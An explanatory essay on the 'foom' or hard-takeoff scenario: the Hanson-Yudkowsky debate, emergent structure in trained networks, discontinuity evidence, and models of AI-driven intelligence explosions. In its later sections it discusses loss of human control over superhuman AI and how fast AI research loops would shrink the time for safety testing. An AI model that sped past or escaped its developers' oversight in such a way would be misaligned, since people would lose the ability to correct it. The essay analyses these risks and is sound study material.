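# Powerful AI from a single training run: the "foom" scenario, emergent internal structure and the difficulty of planning for safety

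## What is the scenario, and how did it come to be about a training run?

"Foom" is an informal name for a scenario in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system or project would rise from modest to far-beyond-human capability within days to months. It is also called hard takeoff. "Takeoff" alone is a broader term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, whether that takes a week or thirty years. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated foom at length on a blog in 2008, and the word has remained in use since.

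In one version of the scenario, an AI becomes powerful within a single training run. A company starts a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside a program so that it scores better on some body of data or set of tasks. At the start the program produces gibberish. Weeks or months later it can do most of what human experts do, and a fair amount that none of them can. Nobody designed its internal structure, so the engineers have no list of parts to check, and nobody had a similar system to practise on beforehand. The people responsible have to prepare without knowing how the system will work or when it will arrive, and if it behaves dangerously, they find out late.

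### Training, and two ways to build the same program

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The computer takes an input as a row of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and multiplies and adds according to the formula to produce another row of numbers. People write the pattern of multiplications and additions, called the architecture, but the parameters usually start at random values and get their final ones from training. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a textbook chapter on language models, explains that a loss function measures how poorly the model performs, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters in tiny steps to reduce that loss.

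A network with a single parameter *w* can show how gradient descent works. Suppose the network outputs *w* times its input, and the training data contain one example, the input 2 with the right answer 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss, here the squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves *w* a small distance against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output rises from 2 to 3.6, and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. After more steps, *w* settles close to 3. Training a large model repeats the same kind of step on all its parameters at once, over a very large number of examples, and no one picks the value of any parameter or has a reason for it at any point.

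A training run is one continuous process of this kind. When people run the finished model, its parameters ordinarily stay fixed, and the computer only works through the formula for each new input. The claim that capability jumps during training is therefore about what the adjustments produce, while the claim that a finished system will rapidly redesign itself is about what it does afterwards.

Suppose an engineer wants a program that takes a photograph of a handwritten sum, such as 7 + 5, and prints the total. She can build it from modules, which are parts with a stated function and a defined interface that people can specify and test separately. One module cuts the photograph into two digits, another identifies each digit, and a third adds the two numbers. She may well use a neural network to identify the digits, and train it on labelled pictures of single digits. If that network is right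 on 99% of digits, its mistakes are independent, and the other two modules never fail, she can calculate before assembling the program that it will get at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of sums right. The figure is a minimum because two misreadings will sometimes cancel out. When a total is wrong, she can look at what passed between the modules and find, for example, that the network misread a 7 as a 1.

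She can also train the program end to end, adjusting all its parts together to improve one final score. She then feeds photographs of whole sums to one network and supplies only the correct totals. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter to reduce the error in the total. The network may develop something that works like a digit reader, or some other arrangement that gets the totals right, and her design doesn't determine which. Internal organisation that training produces and no designer specified is called emergent structure. (An emergent ability, by contrast, is a behaviour that is absent in smaller or less trained models and appears in larger or longer-trained ones.) She can still test the whole program on as many photographs as she likes, but she no longer has an intermediate step where she can check that a 7 was read as a 7, so she can't do the calculation that gave 98%.

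### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument fits in a few lines.

1. A single training run can yield a large jump in capability.
2. The structure inside the resulting system is emergent.
3. Nobody can foresee the system's properties well before the run.
4. Nobody can test such a system part by part.
5. Engineers can prepare little before the system exists.

The conclusion is only that safety is hard to plan for, because developers cannot count on having a design to start from, as builders of bridges and aircraft mostly can. A system from such a run might still turn out to be harmless, or its developers might find the time to make it safe once they have it.

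The premises depend on each other less than the list suggests. Emergent structure does not by itself rule out testing part by part, since training might produce recognisable parts that researchers could then find and test. It does not rule out foresight either, because people can predict many things whose inner workings they do not understand. A breeder, for example, can be fairly sure what the next litter will be like. The last premise depends mostly on the jump. If capability arrives in many modest steps, developers can use each system to prepare for the next. With a large jump, last year's model may be a poor guide. Hanson has granted this himself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies AI forecasting, he described early work as a "perfectly plausible" response *if* AI appears suddenly, in one time and place, and can no longer be influenced,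 because people could then act only beforehand and nobody knows when AI will appear. He doubts that it will appear this way, and thinks most of the work should wait.

The scenario combines three separate claims: that capability arrives suddenly, that engineers train the system as a whole, and that they cannot see how the result works. Any of these can be true while the others are false. A program whose programmers wrote and understood every line could still become much more capable suddenly if it happened to be good at improving programs. A system trained as a whole can improve slowly and be fully understood. A statistician who fits a formula for house prices to a table of sales adjusts all the coefficients together to optimize one score, and can then read off how much the formula adds for each extra square metre. With more sales next year, the formula gets slightly better. A system can also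 be opaque even if its builders assembled it from separate pieces. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo at first used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Each network's job was clear, but nobody could explain in any detail how either did it.

Evidence on one of the claims therefore does not apply to the others. A finding that AI progress is smooth would count against a sudden jump, but it would not make trained networks any easier to understand. A method for understanding networks would help with testing, but a developer with three days' warning might not have time to use it.

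### A program that rewrites itself

The scenario began in 1965 as an argument about machine design, not training. The British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

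Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky developed the idea more definitely as "seed AI". This would be a program, perhaps quite limited at first, that understands and rewrites its own source code, so that each improvement makes it better at finding the next. He meant to build one, and in 2006 the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, was openly seeking funds to create a self-improving AI.

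A seed AI takes off suddenly, but its code has to be readable, at least at the outset, because the program must find the part worth changing and change it without breaking the rest. In a written discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky remarked that an AI might have an easier time taking off if its components were more modular than a human's and easier to test locally. Designed parts therefore don't in themselves protect against foom, but they do affect whether anybody can inspect the AI as it takes off.

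*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two men debated this in late 2008, along with a live debate from 2011 and some later papers. Yudkowsky claimed that AI would at some point undergo a fast and local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, and that the resulting system would quickly deliver technologies that would take humans decades. Hanson agreed that an economy with machine intelligence could grow much faster than the present one, but denied that one small part of it would leave the rest behind.

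Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving each other. The company keeps its improvements to itself, improves the tools over many rounds, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If anyone could have taken over the world this way, it was Engelbart, but his team lost most of its funding a few years later and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough to make a tool effective. It also needs "thousands of small insights", which accumulate among a large community of builders and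 users. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself. He thought human brains had a good deal of it and Engelbart's office had little, and that this explained much of why brains took over and Engelbart did not.

Their dispute came from a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, by which he meant the general design of a mind and not just the wiring of a network. He thought that about ten deep insights, possibly only one or two of them really important, separated the AI of the day from something superhuman. He therefore didn't see hardware as much of an obstacle, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe from 1996. Hanson thought content mattered more. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered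 facts about the world by hand into a huge logical database, and whose founder had concluded that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He also expected a capable mind to consist of many modules. Years later, he discussed with AI Impacts his view that human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and use a lot of them for each task.

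After the live debate, Hanson (2011) argued in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the disagreement came down to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He gave a fair account of how foom would follow if they were very chunky and powerful. In this account, a team finds one such insight and builds an AI around it. The AI looks for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together and restructures itself to use what it finds. It repeats this until it learns so well that in a few weeks it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world.

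Much of the argument over whether such insights exist was about chimpanzees. Their brains resemble human brains, yet humans dominate them completely, which suggested to Yudkowsky that a limited change in design can bring an enormous gain in power. Hanson explained the gap by culture. Language and free hands let humans pass on what they learned, but culture gives only minor benefits until it has enough support, and humans crossed that threshold while chimpanzees fell short. He added that whatever appeared first in humans did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their ability to do so grow faster. This is a good reply to the claim about architecture, but it is less reassuring about AI, because Hanson's account also has a modest change producing very large effects once it crosses a threshold. In his account those effects came slowly because culture took many generations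 to accumulate. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't show how long the same accumulation would take a machine that can read everything at once.

Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to come from insight, while Hanson expected a large community to build it slowly. Neither man expected a training run to be the main step. Few people in 2008 expected a short program to extract the necessary knowledge from a large amount of text.

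### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that started from random play and learned without any human games. It had one network instead of the earlier program's two. For each position, this network gave probabilities for the possible moves and an estimate of who was winning. The program played against itself, searching ahead through possible continuations at every turn, and the search gave better move probabilities than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results more closely, which improved the next round of search. After three days the program played at a superhuman level.

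Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. The program got stronger without centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go, which on Hanson's view should have been a barrier to rapid gains. A single laboratory had pulled ahead with a system simpler than its predecessor, and it had not needed a market full of specialised components. In only about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that the contest was no longer interesting. Most of Yudkowsky's argument in 2008 had rested on self-improvement, but this case involved none in the sense of a program redesigning itself, and he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM."

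That sentence changes what the scenario is about. The rise in ability now comes from an ordinary optimisation procedure that humans set up and apply to a simple network. The two years cover several programs, with a good deal of human redesign between them, so they show fast progress by a research team. Only the three days were a single run, and they were spent on a game with exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result at the end of each game, conditions that hardly anything outside games provides. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. He replied that humans had needed centuries to learn the same closed system, and that anyone who now expected the messiness of the real world to prevent such a rapid rise should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

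Hanson replied within days. His question had always been whether one system could get ahead of the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy, and he thought one more narrow success was little evidence on that. Computer science already had simple, general tools that are superhuman at what they do, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. But people solve most problems with combinations of simple tools, which get so complicated that managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. He saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool missing, or close to it. He thought the best evidence on whether broad ability requires complexity would be how complex broadly able systems are, and the human brain was the only example so far.

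He was asking for a kind of evidence that did not exist yet, and one reader who leaned towards his side made the request more precise. This reader would move strongly towards Yudkowsky if scientists came to agree that the human brain is simple and homogeneous after all, or if AI systems built up a long record of becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

Large language models, which within a few years could write essays, translate and program using one repeated design, fit the second finding only if complexity means the complexity of the code people write. That code is short relative to what the model can do. But the trained model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and these may well contain the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought necessary, found by gradient descent instead of his community of tool builders. On this reading, Hanson could still be right about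 how much detail a capable mind contains, even though Yudkowsky was right about how little people would have to design.

### What Yudkowsky revised, and how the predictions fared

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" over the 2010s than in the picture he had argued for to Hanson, a difference he considers to be for the worse. The investor Jaan Tallinn, summarising Yudkowsky's position as he understood it, wrote that a discontinuity could come either from an AI improving itself or from turning up the parameters of a machine-learning experiment. Yudkowsky replied that these were two separate claims, even if both things could happen at nearly the same time. He was confident that an AI that reaches a high enough level, which he placed not very far above human level and possibly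 below it, can climb from there to superintelligence. He said only "maybe" to the claim that there are stretches before this point in which more computation or longer training is enough to raise performance a great deal.

Yudkowsky, the scenario's best-known proponent, was confident about what a system would do once it was capable, but less sure of the training-run version of foom. A reader can accept or reject his confident claim without deciding whether capability will jump or grow gradually during the run itself.

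In 2023 someone scored the collected debate on the questions where evidence had come in, judging for each one which man's followers would have been more surprised.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc's hand-entered knowledge a promising route? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer emulation of a scanned brain? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
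| Can AI systems readily share what they have learned? | Hardly | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system carry over to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more, algorithms or hardware? | Algorithms | Hardware, along with content | Hanson |
| Does AI need the stored knowledge of humanity? | It can skip much of it | Yes | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| Does progress come from a few large insights or many small ones? | A few | Many | Depends on the reading |

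The scorer put Hanson slightly ahead, based on a small number of questions. Commenters disputed much of the table. On sharing, the scorer had pointed out that averaging the parameters of two image models can produce a working mixture. Commenters objected that this generally requires models with the same starting point and some shared early training, and that there is no easy way to transfer what has been learned between two language models trained independently. On insights, the scorer cited the head of OpenAI, who had attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred little things, but a commenter thought the main difference was a lot more computation. Another argued that Hanson's view, taken literally, implied that deep learning could not work at all, since general ability was supposed to need custom engineering for each skill. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued in the debate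 for simple architectures that generalise across many fields, and remarked that humans design cars without having a special brain region for it. The scorer searched the text of the debate for that passage and did not find it.

If people still disagree about how a prediction came out after the evidence is in, it was probably not much of a prediction, as one reviewer of the scoring pointed out. The verdict on hardware is better supported than most of the others. By the scorer's account, the computation used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and the growth was nearly always essential to the results. Yudkowsky has attributed this to the limitations of researchers, who might have needed less computation if they had been cleverer. Even if he is right, those limitations still shape the scenario. A foom that needs a warehouse of specialised chips starts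 in a large company, costs a great deal, and is hard to hide. The older image of a brain in a box in a basement has therefore lost support, although the researcher Steven Byrnes made a new case for it in 2025.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, whereas language models begin with an enormous quantity of human writing. If broad ability continues to depend on that writing, the content that Hanson thought would take an economy to accumulate already exists in a form that a training run can absorb. His premise about content would then be correct, but it would offer much less protection against a fast rise than he supposed.

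### "Grown, not crafted"

The claim in its present form comes from a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's thesis is that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is loss of control over it. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and in *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the title: AIs are code running on computers, yet they violate many assumptions that people usually make about human inventions.

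Engineers write and understand the code used to train an AI. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, also on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this code, which adjusts the numbers, from the AI, which is the adjusted numbers. Experts can know a great deal about the code, including many subtle tricks for getting more capable models out of it, and very little about the resulting AI. Many disputes over whether "anyone understands AI" seem to arise because some people mean the training code and others mean the AI it produces.

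Yudkowsky and Soares contrast trained networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained the meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Researchers celebrate much smaller successes with trained networks. At the end of 2024 the research lab Transluce investigated why a language model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the parts that were most active on the word "bigger" also responded to the September 11 attacks, to dates in general and to Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed that the same repair would have been trivial in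 a five-line program. He and Soares guess that such research is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. A range that wide suggests that nobody has measured this, and both men were already strongly committed to the pessimistic end.

However, Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer scientist who has no part in their campaign, shares their basic observation. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), he compared language models to a tomato plant, which one can water and weed around without having any idea how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't hold that this ignorance must be permanent. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle. Their view of insight has also moved somewhat since 2008. In *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*,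 they write that AI ideas that look simple in retrospect can take decades of toil to find. This is closer to Hanson's picture of research than the idea of a handful of revelations in a basement is.

The word "grown" conveys two of the three claims, that a system is trained as one whole and that the result is opaque. It doesn't support the third, suddenness. If anything it suggests the opposite, since tomatoes take months to grow and a gardener can check on them every day. One of MIRI's arguments for speed is that AI faces fewer physical limits than the human brain did. The width of the birth canal limited brain size, and evolution could not widen it much without making walking harder, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI infers that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. This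 is a reason to doubt that progress will stop at human level, but it does not show that progress will cross that level within one training run. To judge that, one has to look at how capability has grown as runs became larger.

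## Could one training run produce a sudden jump in capability?

Every large training run includes a steep rise from gibberish to competence, but that rise doesn't disrupt anyone's plans if last year's model was already nearly as good. The first premise holds only if the finished model is far more capable than the best one before it.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance well above what past progress predicts, and measures it by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can.) In 2007, computer chess gained a bit over five years' worth of progress at once. Jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, at least on natural measures that people were trying to improve. AI Impacts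 had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. The count excludes jumps from zero to one, because every new product makes one when it first appears. Since large jumps are so rare, anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason specific to AI.

However, this tally counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress, so it would miss a two-year jump. A jump of that size could still catch AI developers unprepared, because a two-year-old model is badly out of date. The base rate is therefore good evidence against a leap from modest ability to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence against smaller jumps that would still make planning difficult.

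### One algorithm, or one missing skill

If Yudkowsky's handful of deep insights amounted to one simple algorithm, the first run to use it would far outperform all earlier ones. People who believe in such an algorithm point out that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and that the mental moves needed for Go might be nearly all that other intellectual work requires. Deep learning could already be this algorithm. The main remaining step would then be collecting enough hardware, which usually happens gradually. AI Impacts responds to the possibility of a still undiscovered algorithm by arguing that discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. This argument concerns inventions in general and doesn't settle whether intelligence is an unusually simple one.

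Gradual progress can also have an abrupt result when many things have to go right together. Suppose a project has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 0.6% of such projects. At 99% it completes about 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. Reliability per step rises by only about five percentage points, but to a customer the system goes from useless to dependable. Arguments for a "threshold of generality" usually rest on something like this: an AI that lacks one necessary skill needs a person's help, so gaining that skill lets it work alone.

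By the time an AI can do a whole job, it may be far better than people at some parts of it. A car that is safe enough to drive alone in all conditions is probably much better than a human at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts responds that people rarely have to hand over a whole job at once. Drivers used computers for navigation long before computers could steer, so self-driving cars will not bring a jump in navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't apply to every skill, because a human driver can't use the speed of a computer that thinks fast but drives badly.

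One economic argument is that a threshold in capability need not produce a jump in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful when their bullets flew at just over 500 metres a second, gun makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Nuclear weapons may be a real case, since they were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in value for money. This argument is reassuring about economic growth but less so about safety, because capability could still jump, and a high price would not make a dangerous system safer.

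AI Impacts responds differently from Hanson to the comparison with chimpanzees, which he and Yudkowsky argued over in 2008. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and by that standard humans may not have been so far ahead of earlier hominids. If it had selected for science or engineering, AI Impacts suggests, there would probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that did human things somewhat badly. AI companies do select for usefulness, so their systems should pass through a stage of doing these things somewhat badly.

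Language models improved quickly between GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes GPT-2 as largely babbling. GPT-3, which had basically the same design but used more computation and data, could hold a coherent dialogue, translate and write working code. This is probably the best modern example of a single run producing a jump just by being bigger. AI Impacts objected to the idea of such jumps on the grounds that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a great deal of it by the time anything important happens. Developers weren't yet doing that before GPT-3. The objection is stronger today because the gain is well known and companies compete to carry out the largest training runs they can afford.

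### Hundreds of thousands of copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware that trained one model can immediately run many copies of it. To process one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, a network with *N* parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. In training, the computer must also calculate how to change each parameter, which takes about 4*N* more operations per token. A training run over *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

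If the run lasts *T* seconds, the hardware performs 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. A copy of the finished model that produces *r* tokens a second needs 2*Nr* operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives the number of copies that the same hardware can run at once:

(6*ND*/*T*) ÷ (2*Nr*) = 3*D*/(*T* × *r*)

The size of the model cancels out. If training uses 20 trillion tokens (*D* = 2 × 10¹³) and takes 100 days (*T* = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), and each copy produces 10 tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as people talk, the result is (6 × 10¹³) ÷ (8.64 × 10⁷), or about 690,000 copies. Together they would write as much text as the training set contains in about 33 days, a third of the training time.

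The formula counts only arithmetic, but the copies also need memory for the parameters and for a running record of the text each one is working on. Chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating text one token at a time than when training on large batches, because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. The figure of 2*N* also leaves out the extra work of consulting earlier tokens for each new one in a long text. If all this cut the output to a tenth, there would still be 69,000 copies.

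AI Impacts thinks that being able to run many copies of a new model at once does not amount to a jump in capability, because software is normally easy to copy. A new audio player can go onto millions of machines as soon as it is finished, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Similarly, a new model replaces hundreds of thousands of copies of the old one on the same hardware. Copying can amplify a jump in quality, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

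The reply is right about copying by itself, but copying a model and crossing a threshold of reliability can together increase capability more than either can alone. If the old model needs a person to check its work, the number of people available limits how many copies are worth running. A new model that needs no checking removes that limit, so all the available hardware becomes useful at once, even if the new model is only slightly more reliable at each step.

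### Slightly worse systems come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known general case against a jump in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the world. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate.

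The argument also applies to the advantages that machines are supposed to have over people, such as speed, scale and ease of copying. If these are easy ways to make an AI more competent, developers will use them long before it reaches human level to make up for its remaining weaknesses, rather than saving them for a sudden boost at the end.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky doubted that the weaker systems would affect the economy much first, partly because laws and bureaucracy would delay their use. He thought the output figures could look ordinary until very late. The evidence so far somewhat favours Christiano, because investors have put enormous sums into AI systems well short of superintelligence, which there would be no reason to expect if AI arrived out of nowhere. One researcher who expects a slower takeoff still considers this only modest evidence, favouring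 that view by about two to one.

The first premise could also be true in a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test, because the test measures only world output. Output could double in four years because of many good AI systems, and one training run could still produce a model two years ahead of the rest. The people responsible for that run would face much the same difficulty as in a fast takeoff, though in a world that took AI more seriously and had better tools for dealing with it.

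Hanson's evidence comes from innovation in general. Studies tend to find that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Citations to scientific papers are distributed similarly across fields, after adjusting for each field's average, and Hanson sees no sign that AI research advances in unusually large steps. Citations are an indirect measure, since they show how much other researchers used a paper and not how much any machine improved. Every field also has a few papers with an enormous number of citations. Any particular advance is therefore unlikely to be huge, but decades of research may well produce some that are.

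### A new kind of AI from a small team

Byrnes, who revived the older image of foom in 2025, concedes that valuable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have been made many years earlier, though he mentions wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also accepts that language models improve gradually, but he doesn't think they will ever reach superintelligence, no matter how much developers enlarge them or add to them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different, far more efficient kind of learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

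His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Based on his views about what the brain computes, he guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He expects it to take a thousandth of the computation that went into training language models in 2022.

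Byrnes expects a sudden jump because he thinks a brain-like AI would start without the advantage language models had. They became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, which in his view also limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and he argues that anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from doing impressive work earlier. Once it does something clearly relevant to general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to need only another 0 to 30 person-years of research and to arrive within two years. At the low end, a single training run could pass both points in the same week. The AI does not have to improve itself for this to happen, so his scenario is a nearly pure example of the first premise.

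The objection closest to Christiano's is that a weaker version of the new method will come first. It might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and developers would run it on a large cluster of chips or combine it with language models. The researcher who gave the two-to-one figure expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of separately useful innovations, perhaps twenty, each of which might take researchers a long time to find. A reader on Byrnes's side pointed out that copying is different from inventing. People developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until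 the last piece is in.

Byrnes answers that early versions of the new method will exist, but few people will care because language models will already do everything those versions can do, and do it better. This is plausible, and it implies that as language models improve, a rival method must achieve more before anyone outside a small group notices it, so people get less warning. But it doesn't show that the last stretch of development, after the method becomes impressive, will be short. Twenty innovations could just as well be spread over that stretch as over the one before it.

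Evidence from Go supports both sides. Between roughly the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat beyond the best, while its total computation less than tripled. Daily tests would have caught it in that range only once or twice. Byrnes's critic replied that measurements within a single run can make progress look too fast, because developers choose the network's size and schedule of adjustments to suit the end of the run. The critic estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Go programs as a whole also took many years to cross the human range.

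The same critic put the chance that a small team with little hardware takes an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before anyone better funded has built a powerful AI, at about 3%. The critic thought a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress was more likely, at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% at some point before superintelligence. These are one person's rough guesses, but they vary greatly with the size of the jump. Someone can reasonably dismiss the small-team scenario and still think a two-year leap likely enough to prepare for.

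In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced a test built on a complex board game. The early results give some support to Byrnes's diagnosis of language models, though not to the idea that the remedy is simple. They suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience, the ability Byrnes thinks matters most.

### A loop that runs through many training runs

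Capability could also rise very fast without a jump in any one run. In a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, each model helps to build the next, and new models arrive faster and faster. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two economists, warns that the term's many definitions have caused a lot of confusion. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wants to know whether progress, already rapid for five years, will accelerate. An AI can do a good deal of useful research without making progress accelerate.

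Eth and Davidson show why with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the one after takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing, because good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third a little over one, and the total approaches a limit of eight months. In the model, progress becomes infinite at that point, though in reality some physical limit would stop it earlier.

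Software doubles when the same hardware yields twice as much useful thinking. The dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down is where each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this with a number *r*, the returns to software research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but twice the workforce does it, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes one month.

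| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 24 days | 21 days | 19 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

Nobody can yet measure *r* for fully automated research, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. These figures cover only efficiency, so Eth and Davidson also allow for gains in what AI can do, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while researchers had growing amounts of hardware for experiments, and their scenario holds hardware fixed. Since the range includes 1, it does little to settle whether progress would accelerate in this way,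 and they put the probability that it would at 30 to 60%.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median *r* of 1.2 and added a ceiling on how good software can become. They assumed that full automation initially makes software progress about eight times faster. Their model gives about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. A thirtyfold speed-up over a year would probably require a radically new approach. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

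Training time is one of the main limits on the loop's speed. Researchers can find a better algorithm in a week, but training a model that uses it may take months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the resulting delay. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training time must also halve. Developers can halve it by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, a delay of about 20%.

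The delay from retraining is longer if full automation comes as a surprise, when training runs still take 100 days because developers have had no reason to shorten them. In one version of the model, the explosion then takes 16 months, compared with 5 without retraining. If the initial run takes 30 days, the explosion takes 10 months. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs have already become shorter or developers can get large improvements without retraining.

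Unlike a sudden jump, the loop produces intermediate models that someone could test, but the time for testing shrinks. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before. The tenth run then lasts less than five days, and however many runs there are, they take less than eight months in total. A company that insisted on a month of tests between models would give up most of its speed, so the warning from those tests is only useful to a developer willing to slow down.

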